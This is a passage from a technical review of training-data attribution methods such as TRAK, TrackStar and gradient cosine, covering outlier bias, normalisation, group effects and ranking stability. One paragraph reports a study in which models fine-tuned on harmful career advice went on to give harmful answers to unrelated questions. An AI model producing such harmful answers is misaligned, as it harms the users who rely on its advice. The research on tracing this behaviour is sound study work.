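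The decoys also showed the effect of Q. The model had nearly memorised the documents about the facts, so their Q was 0.007 to 0.009, compared with about 0.17 to 0.20 for the poorly fitted decoys. Multiplying by Q therefore gave each decoy roughly 20 to 30 times the weight of a genuine source. TRAK ranked a decoy first for every question, and its recall fell to about zero. Without Q, a version of TRAK with a larger projection had an average recall of 0.40. When there were no decoys, removing Q made little difference to TRAK.

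CATT suits log-odds unusually well because the model trained on each document between 4 and 200 times, which leaves tiny residuals on the tokens that state the facts. The fine-tuning also badly damaged the model's general knowledge. On a standard exam-style test, the base model scored 49.5%, while three of the fine-tuned models scored between 19.7% and 33.9%. The tasks hardly require gradients, because the function names and property words are so distinctive that BM25, a keyword search that uses only the text, had an average recall of at least 0.96 on every task.

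### Retraining without the top-ranked examples

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, but not whether removing them lowers the model's accuracy on that fact. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, a dataset of real facts with about 1.56 million training examples, each a Wikipedia sentence with a word or phrase blanked out. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that it had learned from this data. For each ranking, they removed 11,522 examples, the number that the dataset's annotations link to these facts, and repeated the fine-tuning with eight random seeds. Models trained on the full dataset answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each removal.

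| Ranking | Original score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

The standard errors are 2 to 4 points. For TRAK, which already uses log-odds, the change is to remove Q. Here the choice of loss matters far more than which tokens are selected. Part of TRAK's large gain may come from a weak starting point, because this test used one trained model, whereas Park and colleagues average over several.

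A score without the residual predicts the effect of removal better in this test, possibly because the test removes about 230 examples per fact at once. A score that includes the residual can miss a group of similar examples, as happened in Hammoudeh and Lowd's removal test with image classifiers.

Removing all the annotated examples lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples chosen by keyword search, which included 76% of the annotated ones, lowered it by 15. The model evidently relies heavily on examples that don't state the facts. Some of these probably teach what kind of answer a question calls for, since removing the examples chosen by log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, such as other birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points. Still, the log-odds rankings were no less specific than the originals. Removing the examples TRAK chose lowered accuracy on the 50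 chosen facts about twice as much as on related facts when TRAK used Q, and more than three times as much when it didn't.

### Why TrackStar scales gradients to unit length

Training documents vary widely in length, and each token adds to its document's gradient. For equally large token gradients, a document with 100 times as many tokens has a gradient ten times as large if the token gradients are perpendicular, and 100 times as large if they point in the same direction. Long documents can therefore score highly for many unrelated predictions, even when the model predicts each of their tokens fairly well.

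Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, remove this advantage with TrackStar. It adjusts the document and test gradients for curvature, divides each by its norm and takes their dot product. The result is a cosine, which Chang and colleagues note is equivalent to ℓ-RelatIF. Dividing by the norm removes the effects of a document's token count, its average residual and the model's general sensitivity to it.

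Researchers tested TrackStar on an eight-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data. For each of about 5,400 factual questions, they retrieved the ten highest-ranked passages and checked whether any of them stated the answer. They also trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Ranking | Questions with the answer in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
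|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83% |

The dot product often returned long, irrelevant passages. Scaling gradients to unit length accounts for most of TrackStar's improvement over it. The normalised rankings found passages with a larger effect on the answer, so much of what normalising removes appears to be noise. Chang and colleagues had some reason to expect a smaller effect, because normalising demotes passages with a large overall effect on the model, and such passages could still strongly affect the answer.

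They also tried TRAK on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Its average reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a supporting sentence always comes first, was 0.401 with only 300 irrelevant sentences per question but 0.001 on the full set. They blame the lack of unit-length scaling and the practice of correcting for confidence once per example instead of once per token. Q had little effect here, unlike in CATT, because it ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0. Loss gradients also worked better than the alternatives they tried. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from CATT, because the pretraining run passed over its data only twice, and a high Q means the model had not memorised most of the text.

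A normalised score can also predict behaviour when the training example's loss doesn't. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 5,900 examples of harmful career advice, after which the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. One model did so 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made almost no difference. Gradient cosine worked nearly as well as EK-FAC in these tests, but an example's loss or length was not very predictive.

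### What normalising leaves unsolved

Dividing a document's gradient by its norm rescales all its tokens equally, so poorly predicted tokens still outweigh confidently predicted ones. In the earlier example, if the 100 other tokens in document A also have a probability of 0.5 and the token gradients within each document are perpendicular, both documents' gradients have a norm of about 5. Normalising reduces their scores from 0.01 and 0.05 to 0.002 and 0.01, so the irrelevant document still ranks higher. The log-odds correction has to be applied before the token gradients are summed.

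Normalising can also replace a preference for long documents with one for short ones. Suppose a document's token gradients are equal in length and perpendicular to one another, and one of them points in the same direction as the test gradient. The document's cosine with the test gradient is then 0.1 if it has 100 tokens, but 0.5 if it has only four. Yu and colleagues suspect that this is why TrackStar still failed on the short decoys after both of their changes, but they haven't tested this.

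Repetition also remains a problem, because the gradients of ten copies of a slightly relevant phrase point in roughly the same direction and add up to a larger total than the gradients of ten unrelated phrases. In one case Chang and colleagues describe, the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, and one of TrackStar's top three passages repeated a website notice that an entry was available only in English. For a correct answer about where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an irrelevant podcast listing.

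Many passages also ranked highly because they resembled the questions' template. To reduce this, TrackStar estimates its curvature matrix partly from the test questions, which shrinks gradients along the directions the questions share. On the Wikipedia sentences, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365. The correction requires a set of questions of the same type, so it is less useful for explaining a single unusual output.

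### Answer format and gradient direction

Normalised scores depend on the direction of a gradient, which may reflect the form of a text more than its content. To separate the two, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks covered subjects such as general knowledge, school mathematics and computer code, and the formats included true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON, a structured data format. The researchers computed gradients over the answer tokens of 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets.

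For each pair of datasets, Kim and colleagues averaged the cosines between the gradients of all pairs of examples and corrected the average for gradient variation within each dataset. Different benchmarks with the same answer format had a similarity of about 0.4. The same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a similarity near zero, about the same as datasets that shared neither subject nor format. The pattern held across eight models from four families and from early pretraining onwards. They left the embedding tables out of the gradients, so the result doesn't simply reflect shared answer words.

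The same tendency appears in a dataset that other researchers have released. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, ranks examples by gradient cosine so that long answers don't dominate, and keeps the top 5% of a pool of 270,000. When the target was a multiple-choice exam, the share of letter answers was 3.7 times as high in the selection as in the pool. When the target was a set of reasoning problems, the share of answers with written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as high.

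This isn't necessarily a mistake in the estimate of influence, because training on letter answers may well make a model better at giving them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the format often improves benchmark scores. But the experiment undermines the assumption that two examples with similar gradients require the same skill. It measures averages over whole datasets, so content could still determine the ranking of examples that share a format.

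### Which sentences rank highest for grammar and facts

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining in *Under the Influence* to check whether highly ranked sentences contain what the model needed to learn. They removed every sentence with a chosen property from a training corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and a second on the remainder. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because this difference suggests that the removed sentences had taught the first model the answer. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each case had the property. The models followed GPT-2's design and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. All the influence scores used unit-length gradients.

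Each of the four grammatical properties had pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus that on the incorrect one. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right property for sentences like "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for question word order and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative, and 30% for reflexives like "himself". Keyword search found reflexives perfectly, because the word itself identifies them.

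Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But the matches were often literal. Even for words like "anymore", where the match was loosest, only about 30% of the retrieved sentences with the right property used a different word from the test sentence.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and for the model trained on Wikipedia the maximum was 26%. For one method on Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts and 66% mentioned only one. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to unit-length scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Other highly ranked sentences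 contained a phrase like "capital of" but were about a different place.

The low figures for facts may partly reflect the strict definition of success. To prepare the reduced corpus, the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and those that mentioned only one part if it was uncommon. A sentence about one part could therefore have helped to teach the fact but still counted as a miss. Removing these sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on the facts that its training data supported by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. That left 261 facts for the attribution test, all from a single training run.

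## Whether the top-ranked examples explain a prediction

Someone who asks which training examples explain a prediction may want to know any of three things:

- which single example, if removed, would change the prediction most;
- which examples together taught the model to make it; or
- which examples would help a person understand it.

Three positions on outlier bias correspond roughly to these questions. The first is that the rankings are correct, because outliers do move the model more than other examples. The second is that the bias is a defect, because well-fitted examples affect the model in groups and ranking examples individually undervalues them. The third is that the right ranking depends on the user, because a developer wants to see the outliers and an end user does not.

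### Removing one example

An outlier is often the right answer if the question is which single example's removal would most affect a prediction, because a large residual and an unusual input both increase the effect of removal. Barshan and colleagues' retraining test on digits is consistent with this, since the examples selected with RelatIF had no larger average effect on the test loss than those selected with the influence function. For the same reason, high-scoring examples are a good place to look for wrong labels.

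Even when a method correctly identifies the most influential training example, that example may account for very little of the prediction. In that test, leaving out the example raised the loss by about 0.01 on average, which corresponds to a relative drop of about 1% in the probability of the correct label. For a typical test image, the model would have made nearly the same prediction without it.

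### Removing ten similar examples

Suppose a model estimates the probability of a label as (k + 1)/(k + 2), where k is the number of training examples that support the label. With no examples, the estimate is one half.

| Supporting examples | Estimate | Drop if one is removed | Drop if all are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.024 | 0.357 |
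| 10 | 0.917 | 0.008 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.490 |

A lone example has about 22 times the effect of any one of ten similar examples, but the ten together have 2.5 times its effect. If a prediction depended equally on both estimates, a leave-one-out ranking would put the lone example first, even though the ten together contributed more.

The ten separate effects add up to only 0.076, less than a fifth of their joint effect, because each removal leaves the other nine examples in place. For a group of k examples, the joint effect is (k + 1)/2 times the sum, so the shortfall grows with k.

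One could instead credit each example with the rise in the estimate when the model first learns from it. These credits add up to the full 0.417, but they depend on the order in which the model learns from the examples. The first example gets 0.167 and the tenth gets 0.008. Averaging over all possible orders gives each of the ten 0.042, a quarter of the lone example's credit, so the lone example still ranks first. One has to score the ten as a group to find that together they matter more.

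*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) makes the same point with a classifier whose decision boundary depends on pairs of neighbouring points. Removing one point of a pair barely moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. K and Søgaard conclude that it is misleading to call such points uninfluential, and that an example's influence always depends on the other examples in the dataset.

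Larger experiments also show group effects. In the removal tests by Hammoudeh and Lowd and by Yu and colleagues, removing a group of top-ranked examples generally did more damage when the ranking ignored the residual. Sindlinger and colleagues chose grammatical properties and facts that were likely to depend on specific sentences, and still found that interactions between examples mattered considerably.

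This evidence shows that a leave-one-out ranking is a poor guide to the effect of groups, though its scores for single examples can be accurate. Removing one of the ten examples does change the estimate by only 0.008. Ignoring the residual only partly solves the problem with groups, because a score based on direction can show that several examples push the model the same way, but not how many of them would have to be removed to change the prediction.

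There may not be a single right group. In the example, lowering the estimate below 0.75 requires removing nine of the ten supporting examples, and any nine will do. A dataset of 50,000 examples has about 3 × 10⁴⁰ possible groups of ten. Researchers can't test them all, so they use a ranking to propose a group and then retrain the model without it.

### Choosing ten examples to show

A person can read only a few training examples, so an explanation made of them leaves out almost all of the data. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) evaluate the choice of examples separately from the ranking. They worried that the highest-ranked examples may be outliers with little connection to the prediction, or near copies of one another that add no new information.

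Their score treats an explanation as a reconstruction of the test example's loss gradient, g.

1. Compute the gradients of the selected training examples.
2. Find the weighted sum of these gradients that comes closest to g.
3. Adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to one. Irrelevant examples then can't cancel out through negative weights, and a reader can interpret each weight as a share of the explanation.
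4. Call the resulting weighted average ĝ and compare its error with the size of g:

selection relevance = average of ‖g‖² / average of ‖g − ĝ‖²

Schoenegger and Roth report the score in decibels, as ten times its base-10 logarithm. At 0 dB, the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros. At 10 dB, the squared error is a tenth of the squared length of g, and at −10 dB it is ten times the squared length.

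The researchers fine-tuned three small language models on Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and answers. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 had about one billion parameters each, and Qwen 2.5 had half a billion. For each of 1,000 test examples, they ranked 86,600 training examples with two gradient-based methods, DataInf and LESS, and with BM25 keyword search.

They also proposed a selection method based on coverage, which picks examples one at a time from the 100 highest-ranked. The coverage of a selection is the sum of each candidate's similarity to the nearest selected example, so a near copy of an example already selected adds almost nothing to the coverage. A setting λ balances coverage against influence, from influence alone at λ = 0 to coverage alone at λ = 1. In one case they examined closely, several of the five highest-ranked examples had very similar prompts. The method kept only one of these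 at λ = 0.5 and none at λ = 1.

The table shows the selection relevance of ten examples, in decibels. DIVINE is an earlier method that rewards diversity as well as influence. The version of AIDE in the table omits the steps that need class labels.

| Selection | DataInf | LESS | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest scores, positive or negative | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| Most helpful | −21.52 | −21.81 | – |
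| AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | 22.08 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| Coverage and influence, λ = 0.5 | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| Coverage alone, λ = 1 | −19.54 | −19.28 | 15.50 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Scores closest to zero | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

For both gradient-based rankings, every way of choosing among the high-ranked examples did far worse than choosing at random. Selecting for coverage roughly halved the squared error compared with taking the largest scores, but the error was still about 50 times that of a random selection. Keyword search did much better, and balancing its ranking against coverage improved it further. The keyword search scores are so high that the training data may well have contained near copies of some test examples.

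These results are weaker evidence about relevance than they seem. Because the weights add up to one, the reconstruction is an average of the selected gradients, and its error depends heavily on their length. At −22 dB, the error is more than 12 times as long as the test gradient, which is possible only if at least one selected gradient is more than 11 times as long as the test gradient. If all the gradients had length 1, no selection could score below −6 dB. Redundancy lowers the score further, because ten parallel gradients keep their full length when averaged, while ten perpendicular ones shrink to about a third.

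The length effect also helps explain why the least influential examples did best among the gradient-based selections. Schoenegger and Roth argue that removing these examples is least likely to change the prediction, which makes them suitable for an explanation that supports it. But ten examples with gradients of zero would score exactly 0 dB and explain nothing. A score of −0.14 dB probably means that the selected gradients are short or mostly cancel out. Gradient length may not fully explain the ranking, though. In preliminary experiments with other constraints on the weights, including none, Schoenegger and Roth saw no substantial difference in how the selections ranked.

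To validate the score, they trained each model for one more step on the selected examples and checked whether this made its original answer more likely than a step on random examples did. Across all selections, the correlation between selection relevance and this gain was only 0.09. Among selections above 0 dB, it was 0.58, which they take as evidence that the score is useful once it is high enough. But that figure combines all three ranking methods. For keyword search alone, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.53, depending on the model. For DataInf and LESS, it was negative for every model, ranging from −0.06 to −0.42. The validation therefore holds for keyword search but not for the influence scores that the method was meant to assess.

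The experiment is a good reason not to assume that the ten highest-ranked examples explain a prediction well, but it doesn't show that random examples explain it better. Schoenegger and Roth describe relevance as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and they can't tell whether the low scores come from inaccurate influence estimates or from something else.

### What developers and other users want

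Interviews give some support to the idea that the right ranking depends on the user. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who use or build machine-learning systems in fields such as health care, human resources and self-driving cars. None knew of training-data attribution. When asked which training examples might be important, developers mentioned those that were mislabelled, unlike the rest of the data, or close to or far from the decision boundary. A doctor wanted to see similar cases to judge how far to trust the system, but had little time to look at them. Chatbot users were interested in examples that would help them ask better questions.

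Developers and end users don't always want different examples, however. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) lists what each participant in the same interviews wanted. One developer was interested in both outliers and examples similar to the test case. Another wanted similar examples, boundary examples and examples the model was confident about, the last because they show what it has learned. A person's purpose seems to matter at least as much as their job, because mislabelled examples help people find faulty data, while typical ones help them understand what the model does when it works.

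The 2024 paper also surveyed 31 people with experience developing models. Each saw a misclassified bird photograph and an error by a credit-scoring model, and chose which information about the training data would best help them find the cause. They could rank training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight. They could also choose how to measure the effect and how many examples to see, up to ten.

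Participants chose ten examples about 64% of the time and never chose just one. They said a group of examples gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their own theory about its cause. They wanted variety, but not so many examples that the analysis became unmanageable. Because ten was the maximum, the survey doesn't show how many they ideally wanted.

Participants had no clear favourite among the three changes to the data. Extra weight received 39% of the choices, removal 38% and label changes 23%. Nobody chose the standard leave-one-out setting. The preferred change often depended on what the participant thought had gone wrong. For instance, those who suspected that the training images were too similar wanted to add new ones, but a ranking of existing examples cannot show directly which examples are missing.

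These preferences don't show that the chosen examples helped. In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues measured how influential examples affected people's trust in a prediction, but not their understanding of it. They asked 22 people, mainly researchers and students, to decide whether to replace water pipes that a model predicted would fail. Participants saw the ten training pipes with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, both sets or neither, and then rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

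When participants heard that the model was 90% accurate, seeing the ten highest-scoring pipes raised their trust compared with seeing no pipes or only the ten lowest-scoring ones. When they heard that it was 55% accurate, the choice of pipes made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, since the examples didn't persuade people to trust a poor model. But every prediction in the study was that a pipe would fail, and Zhou and colleagues didn't report whether the examples helped people recognise wrong predictions. The researchers also assumed that the highest-scoring pipes would be the most similar to the test pipe, which outlier bias makes doubtful. They didn't compare those pipes with ones chosen for similarity alone.

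A person's reaction also can't show whether an example affected the prediction. A similar case may help a doctor judge a diagnosis even if the model would have given the same diagnosis without training on that case. Examples that look relevant can also leave out something important. In the tests by Nematov and colleagues, RelatIF missed many of the messages that broke a planted rule. An end user whose message a spam filter has wrongly blocked might want to see those exceptions.

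### How much a ranking changes after retraining

Scores differ between training runs because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. To measure how much they differ, K and Søgaard trained small networks on about 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, or on about 800 handwritten letters, varying only the starting parameters. For each of 200 test images, they compared the scores of all the training images between pairs of networks.

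| Score | Correlation, digits | Shared top tenth, digits | Correlation, letters | Shared top tenth, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.04 | 19% | 0.01 | 12% |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 26% | 0.00 | 27% |
| TracIn | 0.78 | 56% | 0.79 | 63% |
| Representer points | 0.86 | 62% | 0.63 | 64% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.96 | 55% | 0.96 | 35% |

Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top tenth, so the leave-one-out rankings barely agreed. The gradient cosines were almost perfectly correlated overall, but many of the top images still differed. This may be because each task had only two classes. Cosines can easily separate the two classes, but the order within a class depends on much smaller differences.

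A stable ranking can still be inaccurate. In K and Søgaard's experiments, representer points, gradient cosine and the gradient dot product were the least sensitive to retraining but the worst at finding examples that an attacker had planted. K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several trained models. They also argue that leave-one-out effects are too unstable to be the standard for judging other scores.

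Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, add that an average effect is useful only if one also knows how much the effect varies. They trained networks on 150 MNIST digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, and measured the effect of every training image on every test image over ten runs, with five checkpoints from each. For each pair of images, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero, and the table shows the mean p-values. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as a reliable effect, and pure noise would give a mean of about 0.5 in a standard test.

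| Score | Digits, new starting parameters | Digits, new batches | Photographs, new starting parameters | Photographs, new batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.331 | 0.025 | 0.692 | 0.487 |
| Influence function | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.575 | 0.484 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.236 |

On the photographs, the effect of a typical training image was indistinguishable from noise. Effects were generally noisier in larger networks. Gradient cosine was much more stable than the leave-one-out effect, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as overconfidence, because a score that hardly changes can't be tracking an effect that varies from run to run. Only a few pairs of images had a consistent effect across runs. The researchers recommend relying on attribution scores only for those pairs, which requires training several models to find them.

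Redundancy makes the effect of a single example smaller and therefore harder to verify, as the ten supporting examples show. Suppose the model's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. Removing one of the ten changes the average by about 0.008. This change would be twice its standard error only after about 350 runs with the example and another 350 without it. Removing all ten changes the average by 0.417, which would be easy to detect after one run with them and one without.

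*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the same noise than K and Søgaard do. It treats the model from each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example changes this distribution, and an attribution method should predict that change rather than the outcome of one run. On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A low correlation with the result of a single retraining doesn't prove that a method is wrong, because even a method that predicts the distribution perfectly can't predict the random part of one run.

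Under this approach, an example can also influence either the average prediction or how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that one training point had the largest effect on the average, while its neighbour had the largest effect on the distribution as a whole. Removing the neighbour moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find images whose removal would make a prediction vary less between runs. Retraining confirmed the predicted change. These images weren't the same ones that most affected the average.

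They also give a new justification for influence functions in deep networks, where the usual assumption of a single lowest point fails. Under certain conditions, including step sizes that shrink over time, they prove that the sensitivity of a training run to one example's weight approaches the influence function at whichever local minimum the run reaches, except for a component along completely flat directions. That component was tiny in their experiments. For a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between this sensitivity and the influence estimate reached about 90% late in training. One can therefore train several models on the full data and shift each by its own influence estimate to approximately sample the models that retraining without the example would produce.

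Whether variation between runs is a problem thus depends on what the ranking is meant to explain. A ranking for one deployed model may be accurate for that model even if another run would produce a different ranking, but a single retraining can't confirm that it is accurate. To learn how a dataset typically affects models trained on it, one needs scores from several runs. Methods designed for this purpose can reduce the variation. *f-INE* reports that, over three runs, the standard deviation of its scores relative to their mean was on average 64% lower than for LESS.

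Summing scores over groups of related examples also makes them more stable, though sometimes only slightly. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data whose training tasks come from known artificial processes. When it ranks the processes instead of individual tasks, its measure of agreement across seeds and checkpoints rises from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions and from 0.80 to 0.84 for TracIn. Two methods can each be reproducible and still disagree about which tasks matter.

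*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated training runs of language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. It groups the training text by domain and finds broadly the same domains among the highest and lowest contributors at each stage of training, except in one run where learning had failed. Changing only the starting parameters made very little difference, and changing the order of the data may have made slightly more. But runs can agree about domains without agreeing about documents, so this result is of little help to someone who wants to know which ten documents explain a particular answer.
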